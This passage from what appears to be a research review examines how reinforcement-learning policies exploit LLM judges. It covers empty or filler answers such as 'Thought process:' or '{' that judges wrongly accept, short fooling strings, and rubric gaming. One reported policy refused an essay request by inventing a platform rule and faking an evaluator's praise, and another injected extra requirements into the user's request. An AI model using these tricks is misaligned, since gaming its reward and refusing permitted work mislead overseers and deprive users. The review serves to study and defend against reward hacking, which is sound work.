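| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.5% | 90.9% (GSM8K and AIME) | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 53.6% (GSM8K) | 14.6% |
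| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.1% | 57.7% (MATH) | 12.4% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 37.3% (GSM8K) | 6.0% |

Among the general-purpose judges, only Qwen2.5-72B and two LLaMA3 models accepted empty answers 80 to 90% of the time, the rate that summaries of this work often give for LLM judges in general. Qwen2.5-72B did so only on mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, never exceeded 31%. The three commercial models did much better on average, rejecting nearly all empty answers on most combinations of response and test set.

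But a judge with a low average FPR can still have a serious weakness on one dataset. Claude 4 Sonnet's FPR for a blank space rounds to zero on the multi-subject questions but is 57.7% on MATH, so testing only on the multi-subject set would have missed the problem. o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 37.3% of GSM8K problems, which are easy arithmetic, but on only 0.9% of AIME problems.

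The specialised judges were just as uneven. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems, but a comma or the word "Solution" on only 0.1%. Omni-Judge accepted "Thought process:" on 54.1% of the multi-subject questions. The third, which Zhao and colleagues call Multi-sub RM, accepted each response on at most 0.5% of questions in four of the sets, but accepted a blank space on 11.5% of NaturalReasoning questions. Even if a judge rejects most of these responses, a policy can exploit it with one that works on the training questions.

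Close variants of these ten responses can also pass. When Zhao and colleagues tried some on GPT-4o, it accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of GSM8K problems, "Solution:" on 36.6%, and "The solution" on only 7.6%. Small changes in wording can raise or lower the rate a lot, and it is hard to predict which.

### Replacing an answer and adding to one

In all these tests, the empty text is the whole submission. A policy might instead attempt a solution that turns out wrong and attach something that leads the judge to accept it. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) measured both cases.

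Their judges give a one-word verdict, which comes down to comparing two numbers. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a score for every word it could write next. Li and colleagues define the gap

F = z_No − z_Yes

where z_No and z_Yes are the scores of the words "No" and "Yes". The judge replies No if F is positive and Yes if it is negative. A string fools the judge on a problem if the judge would otherwise have rejected the submission and the string makes F negative.

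Li and colleagues assembled large pools of short strings that fool particular judges. The strings have perplexities, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, of roughly 1 to 100, whereas the gibberish used in some earlier attacks on language models has perplexities in the millions. A policy could therefore plausibly write such strings on its own. One judge, Qwen3-30B, accepted the word "Okay" followed by a comma as the complete answer to 87% of GSM8K problems, 85% of MATH problems and 65% of AIME problems, while still accepting at least 99.9% of correct answers.

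Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose judges on four test sets, replacing the whole answer with the strings. The false positive rate was above 90% for 22 of the 24 pairs of judge and test set. The exceptions were Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, at 69%, and Qwen2.5-7B on the multi-subject questions, at 79%.

The 90% figure is an *ensemble* rate, which counts a problem as soon as any string in the pool fools the judge on it, so it can be much higher than the rate for a typical string. If three strings each fooled a judge on a different 30% of problems, the ensemble rate would be 90%. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the pool of 936 strings reached 99.85%, but the most effective string reached only 32.7% by itself, and the best 70 together reached 71.0%. The rest came from strings that each worked on a few problems the best 70 had missed. Across all the judges and sets for which Li and colleagues report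 single-string figures, the median string had an FPR of 30.3%, and one in ten exceeded 80%.

The single-string rate gives the reward a policy would earn by repeating one response to every question, as Zhao and colleagues' policy nearly did. A policy could earn the ensemble rate only if it also learned which string to use for each question, which is much harder.

For the second case, Li and colleagues offered the reference answer to one problem as the answer to another. They put this wrong answer into a short sentence, such as "Final answer:" followed by the value, and added a string at the end. The rate fell to 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% for the judges from the Qwen and Gemma families. It was zero for Multi-sub RM and the judge that Zhao and colleagues had retrained.

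These lower figures are also ensemble rates, so the typical single string did even worse. For each judge, they cover 50 problems from each of four sets, and each wrong answer was a single line. The test did not measure whether a page of plausible but mistaken working would make a string more or less effective.

The drop makes sense given what the judge has to notice. Suppose the reference answer is 89. If the submission is only "Okay," nothing in it conflicts with 89, so the judge has to notice that an answer is missing. If the submission is "Final answer: 12" followed by a string, the conflict is explicit, and the string has to get the judge to accept the answer anyway. The first test resembles a policy that no longer attempts the problem, and the second resembles one that still does.

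The second test is more realistic for ordinary submissions, as Li and colleagues say. But isolation still lets a policy submit any text, including an empty answer. If empty answers score higher than honest attempts, training will push the policy towards the case where judges do worst. The figures above 90% are therefore a fair warning about what a judge may accept, but they don't measure how likely a policy is to find it.

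The two teams got very different results for two specialised judges, Omni-Judge and General-Verifier. Li and colleagues also tested Zhao and colleagues' ten responses, and counted a problem if the judge accepted any of the ten. Omni-Judge did so on at most 0.34% of problems in any set, and General-Verifier on at most 0.02%. Zhao and colleagues had found rates of 54.1% and 87.0% for "Thought process:" alone. Neither team explains the difference. It may be because Li and colleagues take the first word of the judge's reply as the verdict. Under Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the verdict comes later, because General-Verifier reasons first and Omni-Judge first copies out the final answer it is grading. The rates for both judges are uncertain until someone repeats the test with the same prompts and the same way of reading verdicts.

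### Accuracy on ordinary answers

Developers use judges despite this weakness because rule-based verifiers reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on ordinary answers to mathematics problems. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four training sets and collected 8,000 answers from several models. GPT-4o then labelled whether each answer matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

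Over 99% of the answers that three widely used rule-based verifiers accepted were correct (their *precision*), but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers (their *recall*). In the terms of interactive proofs, they were nearly sound but well short of complete. Recall dropped to 78% on the hardest of the four sets and below 60% on a set of general science questions. It was also lower on answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms, so a policy loses more reward for correct work as it improves.

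A language model can fix much of this. With a model-based verifier, recall on the hardest set rose from 84% to 92%. Huang and colleagues also built a hybrid in which a small model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. This raised recall by about three points on average and kept precision above 98%. On ordinary answers, then, the judge clearly improves recall while accepting few wrong answers.

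Huang and colleagues then submitted text that no competent grader should accept, including empty characters and garbled text. *Generative* verifiers write out their reasoning before the verdict, and every one they tested was easy to fool, including those trained for grading. *Discriminative* verifiers, which output the verdict directly, were notably harder to fool.

The general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test replied with only YES or NO, as did those of Li and colleagues, and many of them accepted empty answers on most problems. So skipping the reasoning cannot be what protects a discriminative verifier. Its training is a more likely reason, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the verifiers differed in several ways at once.

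Later measurements of one discriminative verifier agree with Huang and colleagues' result. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven open judges on 471 mathematics problems with 14 fixed strings. Thirteen represent families of attack from Huang and colleagues' collection, and the fourteenth is "Thought process:". Some have no content, such as the symbol "{" or a run of random characters, and others contain a claim to be correct or an order to the judge. The discriminative verifier xVerify-0.5B, a very small model, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems.

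A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict these rates. Lyu and colleagues also had six of the judges grade 1,000 answers from the policy they were about to train, half of them right and half wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 98.7%, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the audit problems. In Zhao and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o scored 94.3% and 94.2% on VerifyBench, a benchmark of grading decisions that people have checked, but their average FPRs on the ten empty answers were 66.8% and 14.6%.

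A judge trained to be more accurate can also be less robust. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small reasoning model into a dedicated verifier, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, its balanced accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%. The comparison isn't entirely clean because only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, which by itself can make a judge accept empty answers more often.

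The wrong answers in an accuracy test help explain this pattern, because most are honest mistakes in which a number or expression differs from the reference. A judge can learn to detect such differences very reliably without ever encountering a submission with nothing to compare.

### Two judges released in 2026

Most of the judges discussed so far date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might not have the problem. Lyu and colleagues tested two models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B and Qwen3.8-27B, with the same prompt. It contained the reference answer and the submission but not the question, and it included an instruction to reject nonsensical submissions, "e.g., a random string".

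Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 399 of the 471 problems (84.7%). It accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2%, a fake system notice on 0.6%, and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on seven problems (1.5%) and the word "True" on 0.4%. It accepted none of the other twelve strings.

Among the strings tested, one recent judge has a single serious vulnerability and the other has almost none. If a judge accepts a string zero times in 471 attempts, the string's true acceptance rate on similar problems is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That is good evidence that the judge is robust to that particular string.

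This audit is weak evidence about everything else a policy might write. Qwen3.6-35B failed on only one string, "{", and an audit that had used a colon instead might have missed the failure. Lyu and colleagues note that a string's FPR can differ by as much as 67 percentage points from the average of its own family, so the result for one punctuation mark is a poor predictor of the result for another. They also used the same fixed list of 14 strings for every judge, whereas Li and colleagues built pools of hundreds, many of which worked on only a few problems. A list of 14 would not turn up strings like those. Qwen3.8-27B may well hold up against a larger search, but this audit did not test that.

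A judge's FPR depends on its prompt and the questions it grades as well as on the model. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with "Thought process:" as the answer and the question left out. The FPR was 12.1% on MATH with Zhao and colleagues' prompt, and 86% on a different set of 471 problems with Lyu and colleagues' prompt. Lyu and colleagues also let the judge write up to 1,024 tokens instead of one word. Developers who choose a model because it did well in a published audit, and then write their own prompt, have not tested the judge they are using.

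### Possible explanations

Nobody has established why judges accept empty answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the submission. An empty answer would then pass whenever the judge's own solution was right. They occasionally saw Claude 4 Sonnet judge this way, and other models only rarely. Their only test was to remove the question from the prompt, which sharply reduced how often judges accepted empty answers on mathematics. They call this a partial validation.

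Another of their experiments also fits the idea, although they ran it to see whether reasoning makes judges more robust. They let judges reason before giving a verdict and took the majority of five replies. Qwen2.5-7B then had an average FPR of 87.6% on GSM8K, 51.6% on MATH and 4.2% on the AIME, while Qwen2.5-72B had 95.5%, 81.0% and 38.1%. Both models' rates fall as the problems get harder, as one would expect if a judge accepts an empty answer only after solving the problem correctly.

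But this can't explain everything. When LLaMA3-70B replied without reasoning, its average false positive rate was slightly higher on the AIME (89.1%) than on GSM8K (83.4%), although AIME problems are much harder to solve. And Qwen3.6-35B had no question to solve when it accepted "{".

More broadly, a judge may fill in whatever a submission lacks. Li and colleagues observed this in General-Verifier. When a response broke off early or contained no answer, the verifier supplied answer-like content in its own explanation and then approved it. A judge that cannot see the question might similarly fill an empty submission with the reference answer beside it, and end up comparing the reference with itself. This would explain the Qwen3.6-35B result, and the lower rates when a submission contains a visible wrong answer, which leaves no gap to fill. The explanation is conjecture, since no experiment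 has tested it and Lyu and colleagues report the 84.7% without proposing a cause. Reading the judge's replies to "{" would be an easy first step toward testing it.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges accept the foreign words for "solution" for a different reason: the words look harmless and often appear in collections of questions and answers. The same could be true of "Thought process:", which normally comes before a real attempt. They did not test this either, and it is a weaker explanation for why a blank space works.

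The cause may also differ between judges. Li and colleagues removed from a pool every string that contained an unusual symbol, a verdict word, a label for the answer or reference, or text imitating the markers that separate speakers in a chat. Omni-Judge's FPR on the pool fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so its weakness was almost entirely to formatting. Qwen3-30B's FPR fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because it also accepted strings of ordinary words.

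Li and colleagues also looked inside three judges, comparing each network's final internal state with and without a successful string. The strings tended to shift that state in a shared direction that raises the score of "Yes" relative to "No". Li and colleagues note that this describes the effect but does not yet explain it. They examined only strings that had already worked, and a string can only work by raising "Yes" above "No".

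## Outputs that instruct, reassure or distract the judge

Policies have learned to earn undeserved reward with long outputs as well as with empty answers, which give the judge nothing to check. These long outputs mislead judges in three ways. An output can contain an *injected instruction*, which is text addressed to the judge that directs its ruling. It can contain a claim about its own quality or authority, for example that it meets every requirement. Or it can use a style that the judge favours regardless of content, such as headings and bullet points.

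Of these outputs, only those that instruct the judge count as prompt injection in the security sense. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an attacker who inserts malicious instructions into data that an AI agent may read. The usual test is whether the model then follows them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted a reader's correction that an attack he had covered was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the malicious website. By the same test, a boast or a neat layout that raises the judge's score is not an injection. The judge is instead biased, meaning that it gives weight to something that does not make the answer better.

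An invented rule is phrased as a fact but can work as a planted instruction. If an output states that the user's request is forbidden and the judge marks the answer by that standard, the judge is applying a rule that the policy wrote.

Separating instructions from data would guard a judge against injected instructions but not against outputs that reassure or distract it. During training, a policy can arrive at an injection just by repeating whatever earned reward, whereas in ordinary security work a person plans the attack.

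### A policy that learned to refuse

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) give the most detailed example in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained policies on open-ended requests, which have no reference answer. To measure real quality, they used a strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. It labelled data and evaluated the finished policies, but it never rewarded a policy during training.

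The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, first scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score directly, while others, trained on the reference judge's written reasoning, reasoned first. The team then trained three policies with GRPO on about 117,000 other requests, using the small judges' scores as rewards. At intervals, the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests. If a policy's reward rose while its score from the reference judge fell, the policy was exploiting the small judge.

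That happened with every small judge that gave its score without reasoning. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so judging by the scores alone, training appeared to have worked very well.

The team read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy that had trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The answers were useless, and they all used the same strategy. In one case, the user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing text. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response was over, followed by praise for the refusal that read like an evaluator's note. Next it supplied the text of the supposed rule, which prohibited exactly what this user had requested, including the word count. The rest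 of the output repeated that the request broke the rule and that the refusal was right.

In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the rule as real. It concluded that the refusal was appropriate because the essay was not allowed, reported "no adversarial content", and scored the answer 9 out of 9.

This output combines injection with reassurance. The false end marker makes the policy's claim about the answer's quality look as if it came from someone else. The invented rule changes the standard for marking the answer, so a judge that accepts the rule would reasonably give a high score. Refusing also helps, because it is the right response to some requests and the judge's instructions listed harmlessness among the things to consider.

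Early experiments had already produced adversarial outputs, so Liu and colleagues marked where the answer began and ended in the judge's prompt and included a rule that any answer crafted to win a high score was of very poor quality. After seeing the refusals, they changed the prompt's format, content and structure, added wording aimed at this specific pattern, and added rules to the higher-priority system message. The reference judge still failed to detect the strategy, even though OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to resist prompt injection and to rank instructions by their source.

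### Transfer to another judge

The same Llama policy then did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark whose requests came from a different source than those used in training. The benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, had played no part in the training, and it compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model instead of scoring answers one at a time.

The team also trained a second Llama policy with a small judge that compared answers in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. This policy learned different tricks. It still answered the request, but it added many false end-of-text markers and much self-praise, and it restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's, which counted against the competing answer. This is injection in the strict sense, because the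 judge acted on instructions that the policy wrote.

The table shows scores on the benchmark's 250 creative writing requests and 500 "hard prompts", which include software and mathematics problems. It gives the scores with and without the benchmark's usual adjustment for style.

| Model | Creative writing, adjusted | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, adjusted | Hard prompts, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
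| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a scoring judge | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 88.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 31.8% | 8.2% | 8.7% |

By these scores, an 8-billion-parameter policy that had learned to deceive its judge was about as good as o3, then one of the strongest reasoning models. A model from the same family with almost nine times as many parameters scored far lower. Adjusting for style lowered the pairwise policy's score by about ten points, which suggests that its outputs had some of the stylistic features the benchmark discounts, but the policy stayed close to the top.

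The refusal strategy was much less effective on hard prompts, where it scored 39.1%. Part of the gap may come from the baselines, which were o3-mini for hard prompts and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. GPT-4.1 also had to write its own answer to each hard prompt before comparing the two responses, which may have made an unjustified refusal easier to spot. The pairwise policy still scored 86.2% under the same instruction.

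The transfer has limits. Policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their different base models. They tested the pairwise method only on Llama because training with it took roughly six times as long. GPT-4.1 is a single outside judge, from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b.

The small judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning probably picked up its weaknesses along with its way of reasoning, which may be why the strategy carried over to it. When the team trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, the resulting policies earned high scores only from the judges that had trained them. Inherited weaknesses don't explain why GPT-4.1 was also vulnerable.

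### One bias at a time

These outputs combine several tricks, so it is impossible to tell from them how much each one contributed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the tricks by building a known bias into the reward. One judge scored each answer normally. A second checked for one feature and added 0.5 if the answer had it. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise, and a particular layout.

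The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two tasks, instruction following and health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the special layout in health answers, possibly because the policy produced these features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

Rewarding self-praise lowered the policy's scores the most. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the policy's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when it was trained without a bonus. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, and fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. On the instruction-following test, the score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 with the self-praise bonus, and to 27.3 with a bonus for either particular words or layout.

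This harm did not show up on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an LLM judge. The policy that had learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, up from 10.3 before training. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may also favor the learned habits.

Because the team chose the size of the bonus, the experiment shows how a policy responds to a known bias but not how large such biases are in real judges.

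### A judge swayed by layout

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports a bias that nobody had planted, discovered by accident in a study of when models should decline to answer. The study included 16 GRPO runs, which combined four base models with four mixtures of training tasks. In some of these runs, GPT-4o compared the policy's answers to factual questions with reference answers. One run trained Qwen3-4B on such questions alone. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a held-out set of factual questions, stayed flat at about 5% for about 400 steps, then rose sharply to about 95%, according to the same kind of judge.

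The policy had not learned the facts. In a final check on 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. (Su does not explain why this check gave a much lower figure than the training curve.) Grading the same answers five times gave almost the same result, so the errors were not random.

The presentation had changed. The answers were longer, with headings, bold text, bullet points and labelled sections. To test whether layout alone could raise scores, Su had GPT-4o restructure answers from several models without changing their content, then graded them again. Accuracy for the untrained Qwen3-4B on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when a newer model did the restructuring.

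The result is strong evidence that the judge was easy to mislead, but weaker evidence that layout was the only cause. The models that restructured the answers may have known the facts and corrected some mistakes despite their instructions, and Su reports no check for this. The policy itself also supported wrong answers with made-up claims, which may have misled the judge as well. On the training questions, 55% of its answers included a section of invented background information, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

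Su then replaced the judge's long prompt, which was full of worked examples and special cases, with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. The new judge gave a one-word verdict with no random sampling. Su has trained many more policies since without seeing the problem again, but does not say how many. This is encouraging, although the old judge failed in only one run out of 16. If the new judge were just as vulnerable, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no failure in another 16 runs, and it would take 47 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

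It is also unclear why a new prompt might succeed here when Liu and colleagues' changes failed. One difference is that Su's judge, unlike a judge of open-ended essays, had a reference answer, so a short prompt could direct it to make a single comparison with that answer.

### Judges that mark against a rubric

Many developers try to make open-ended judging more exact by giving the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each request. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that policies can game this set-up by satisfying the rubric's literal wording while the answer gets worse, or by exploiting the judge's biases.

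In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers every 25 training steps. The team then calculated the share, by rubric weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit that all three panel models rejected.

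With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of the policy's apparent improvement was not real, according to the panel. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

These answers exploited lenient marking, so they did not need to address the judge or praise themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues reviewed 53,447 cases of lenient marking and sorted them into three types of error. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to name a drug and warn against taking it with alcohol. The judge might give credit for the name alone, count a general remark about being careful as the warning, or accept a discussion of drug safety that never mentions alcohol. Each type made up roughly a third of the cases. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors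 as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions, so the stronger judge appears to have had the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel can miss errors, because their measure would not count an answer as an error if it misled even one member. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also measures reward hacking with a stronger judge and cautions that this judge is not ground truth. Liu and colleagues' results support that caution, since a policy fooled their reference judge without having trained against it. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training set-up only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

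Policies also exploited the rubrics themselves. After a policy was trained with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions, the panel using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of requests. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

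The rubrics encouraged the policy to write this way. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore gain by adding material and lose little if some of it was wrong. Even a judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would reward these answers, so the fault lies in the rubric's criteria, just as it lies in the tests when a weak test suite passes bad code.

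Developers who grade agents with ordinary code may still need a judge for some parts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark set on a simulated phone, where a verifier compares every action that changes something with the expected action. Identifiers must match exactly, but an LLM judge with a rubric assesses free text such as the wording of a message. The verifier also includes checks against hacking. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by an LLM judge alone. These figures don't measure the verifier's robustness to hacking.

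### Injection rates for newer models

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b all date from 2024 or 2025. Figures for newer models cover injection but not judging. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026 that includes a benchmark of *indirect* prompt injection, in which the malicious instructions are in outside content that the model processes.

Models differ widely in how often they give way within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, gives rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models with openly available weights were generally more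 vulnerable. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

A high success rate for injection attacks is a good reason not to use a model as a judge without further testing. A low rate is less informative because judging is a different task. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public injection competition with agents that process emails, documents and code repositories. Such an agent can often do its job while ignoring any instruction it finds there, but a judge has to assess everything in the answer, including claims about the answer's quality. Injection tests also leave out reassurance and distraction, so a model could resist every planted command and still overrate answers for self-praise or bullet points.

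The number of attempts also differs. Gray Swan's figures cover 15 attacks, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies generated more than a million scored answers in a full training run. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, a 2.3% rate over 15 attacks would mean about one success in 650 attempts. Real attacks are not independent, and an untrained policy rarely produces anything as well designed as a professional attack, but GRPO can reinforce even an occasional success.

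## How reinforcement learning finds what the judge wrongly accepts

A flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy sometimes writes text that exploits it and earns a reward. A judge may have several such flaws, and auditing the judge alone does not show which one a policy will exploit first.

### Propensity and exposure

Lyu and colleagues found a way to predict this before training. A pattern's *propensity* is how often the policy produces it before reinforcement learning starts. Its *exposure* is its propensity times the judge's FPR for that pattern, which gives the share of the policy's responses that are rewarded exploits of that kind. Lyu and colleagues usually multiply exposure by the number of responses in a training step, 256 in their runs, to get the expected number of these rewarded exploits per step.

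Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 4% of them contain one exploit and the judge accepts it 63% of the time, that exploit earns 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5 rewards per step. If 0.3% contain a second exploit and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, that one earns about 0.7. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second exploit as more serious, but the first starts with about nine times as many rewards. Its lead also tends to grow, because each reward makes the exploit more common, which leads to more rewards.

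### Planting the exploits

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote any of them in only 19 of its 174,760 responses to mathematics problems. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the patterns combined would have earned less than 0.03 rewards per step.

The team therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce exploit strings before reinforcement learning began, using 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by those strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team prepared three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each rate, while its FPR with any given judge stayed the same. This broke any natural link between what the policy tended to write and what the judges tended to accept. The team then sampled the fine-tuned policies to measure how often they produced each pattern, and recorded the exposures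 before reinforcement learning.

The main experiment had 36 runs and seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, the three policies, and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times. Nine more runs used three other judges on the hard problems to test whether the findings carried over. The last three runs were controls that used the most vulnerable judge and policies without planted exploits.

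Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, and at each step the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. A separate program checked whether answers were correct, but only the judge supplied the reward. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted responses had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

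### Which exploit spreads first

Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which it picked the first exploit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy (lower counts as riskier) | – | 0.379 |

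The last column shows how well each predictor identifies the patterns that a policy exploited at all, across the 24 runs with the four main judges. AUROC is the chance that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. FPR alone does nearly as well as exposure here, since a policy cannot gain from a string that the judge rejects. Exposure is much better than FPR at predicting which of the accepted strings a policy will exploit. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

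The more accurate of two judges was exploited more often. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B to grade more accurately, but policies learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems. The less accurate model it was fine-tuned from was exploited in one of three runs that began with the same policies.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Policies typically collected a few hundred rewards for an exploit (between 234 and 804) before it counted as exploited, so the onset came sooner when the rewards came faster. Lyu and colleagues fitted a formula that estimates the onset step as roughly 280 divided by the exposure. For the two invented exploits, this gives about step 40 and step 410, so the second would begin too late to appear in a 300-step run. In the main runs, policies exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

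The exploit that earns the most rewards at the start should spread first. An audit of the judge cannot reveal which exploit that is, but measuring it takes only about 5% as many responses as a training run. The prediction was correct in all 12 runs, but those runs began from only three starting policies, so the evidence is narrower than it first appears.

Lyu and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with six new starting policies, each with only two planted exploits that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one exploit while either FPR or propensity pointed to the other. The table combines the two runs for each pair.

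| Judge | Exploit | Share of responses | FPR | Rewards per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Yes |
| | Claim of a proof, with none given | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof, with none given | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Yes |
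| | Fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | No |

Predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs. Predictions based on FPR alone would have been wrong in the four runs with the first two pairs, and those based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the two runs with the last pair. Each exploit took hold within the range of steps the team had recorded in advance, but always earlier than the central estimate.

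### Takeovers and patches

Exposure is measured on the policy before training, so it predicts only how exploitation begins. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the second exploit took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

The change happens because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. At first, the policy's other answers are mostly honest attempts at problems it usually gets wrong, so "{", which the judge accepts 69% of the time, scores well above average. Once the policy writes "{" almost every time, 69% becomes the average. "Thought process:", accepted 86% of the time, then scores above its group's average and becomes more common, provided the policy still writes it occasionally. In the fourth run, the exploit with the higher FPR had disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the dominant exploit remained dominant.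 A rare exploit with a high FPR can therefore matter late in training even if it has almost no influence at the start.

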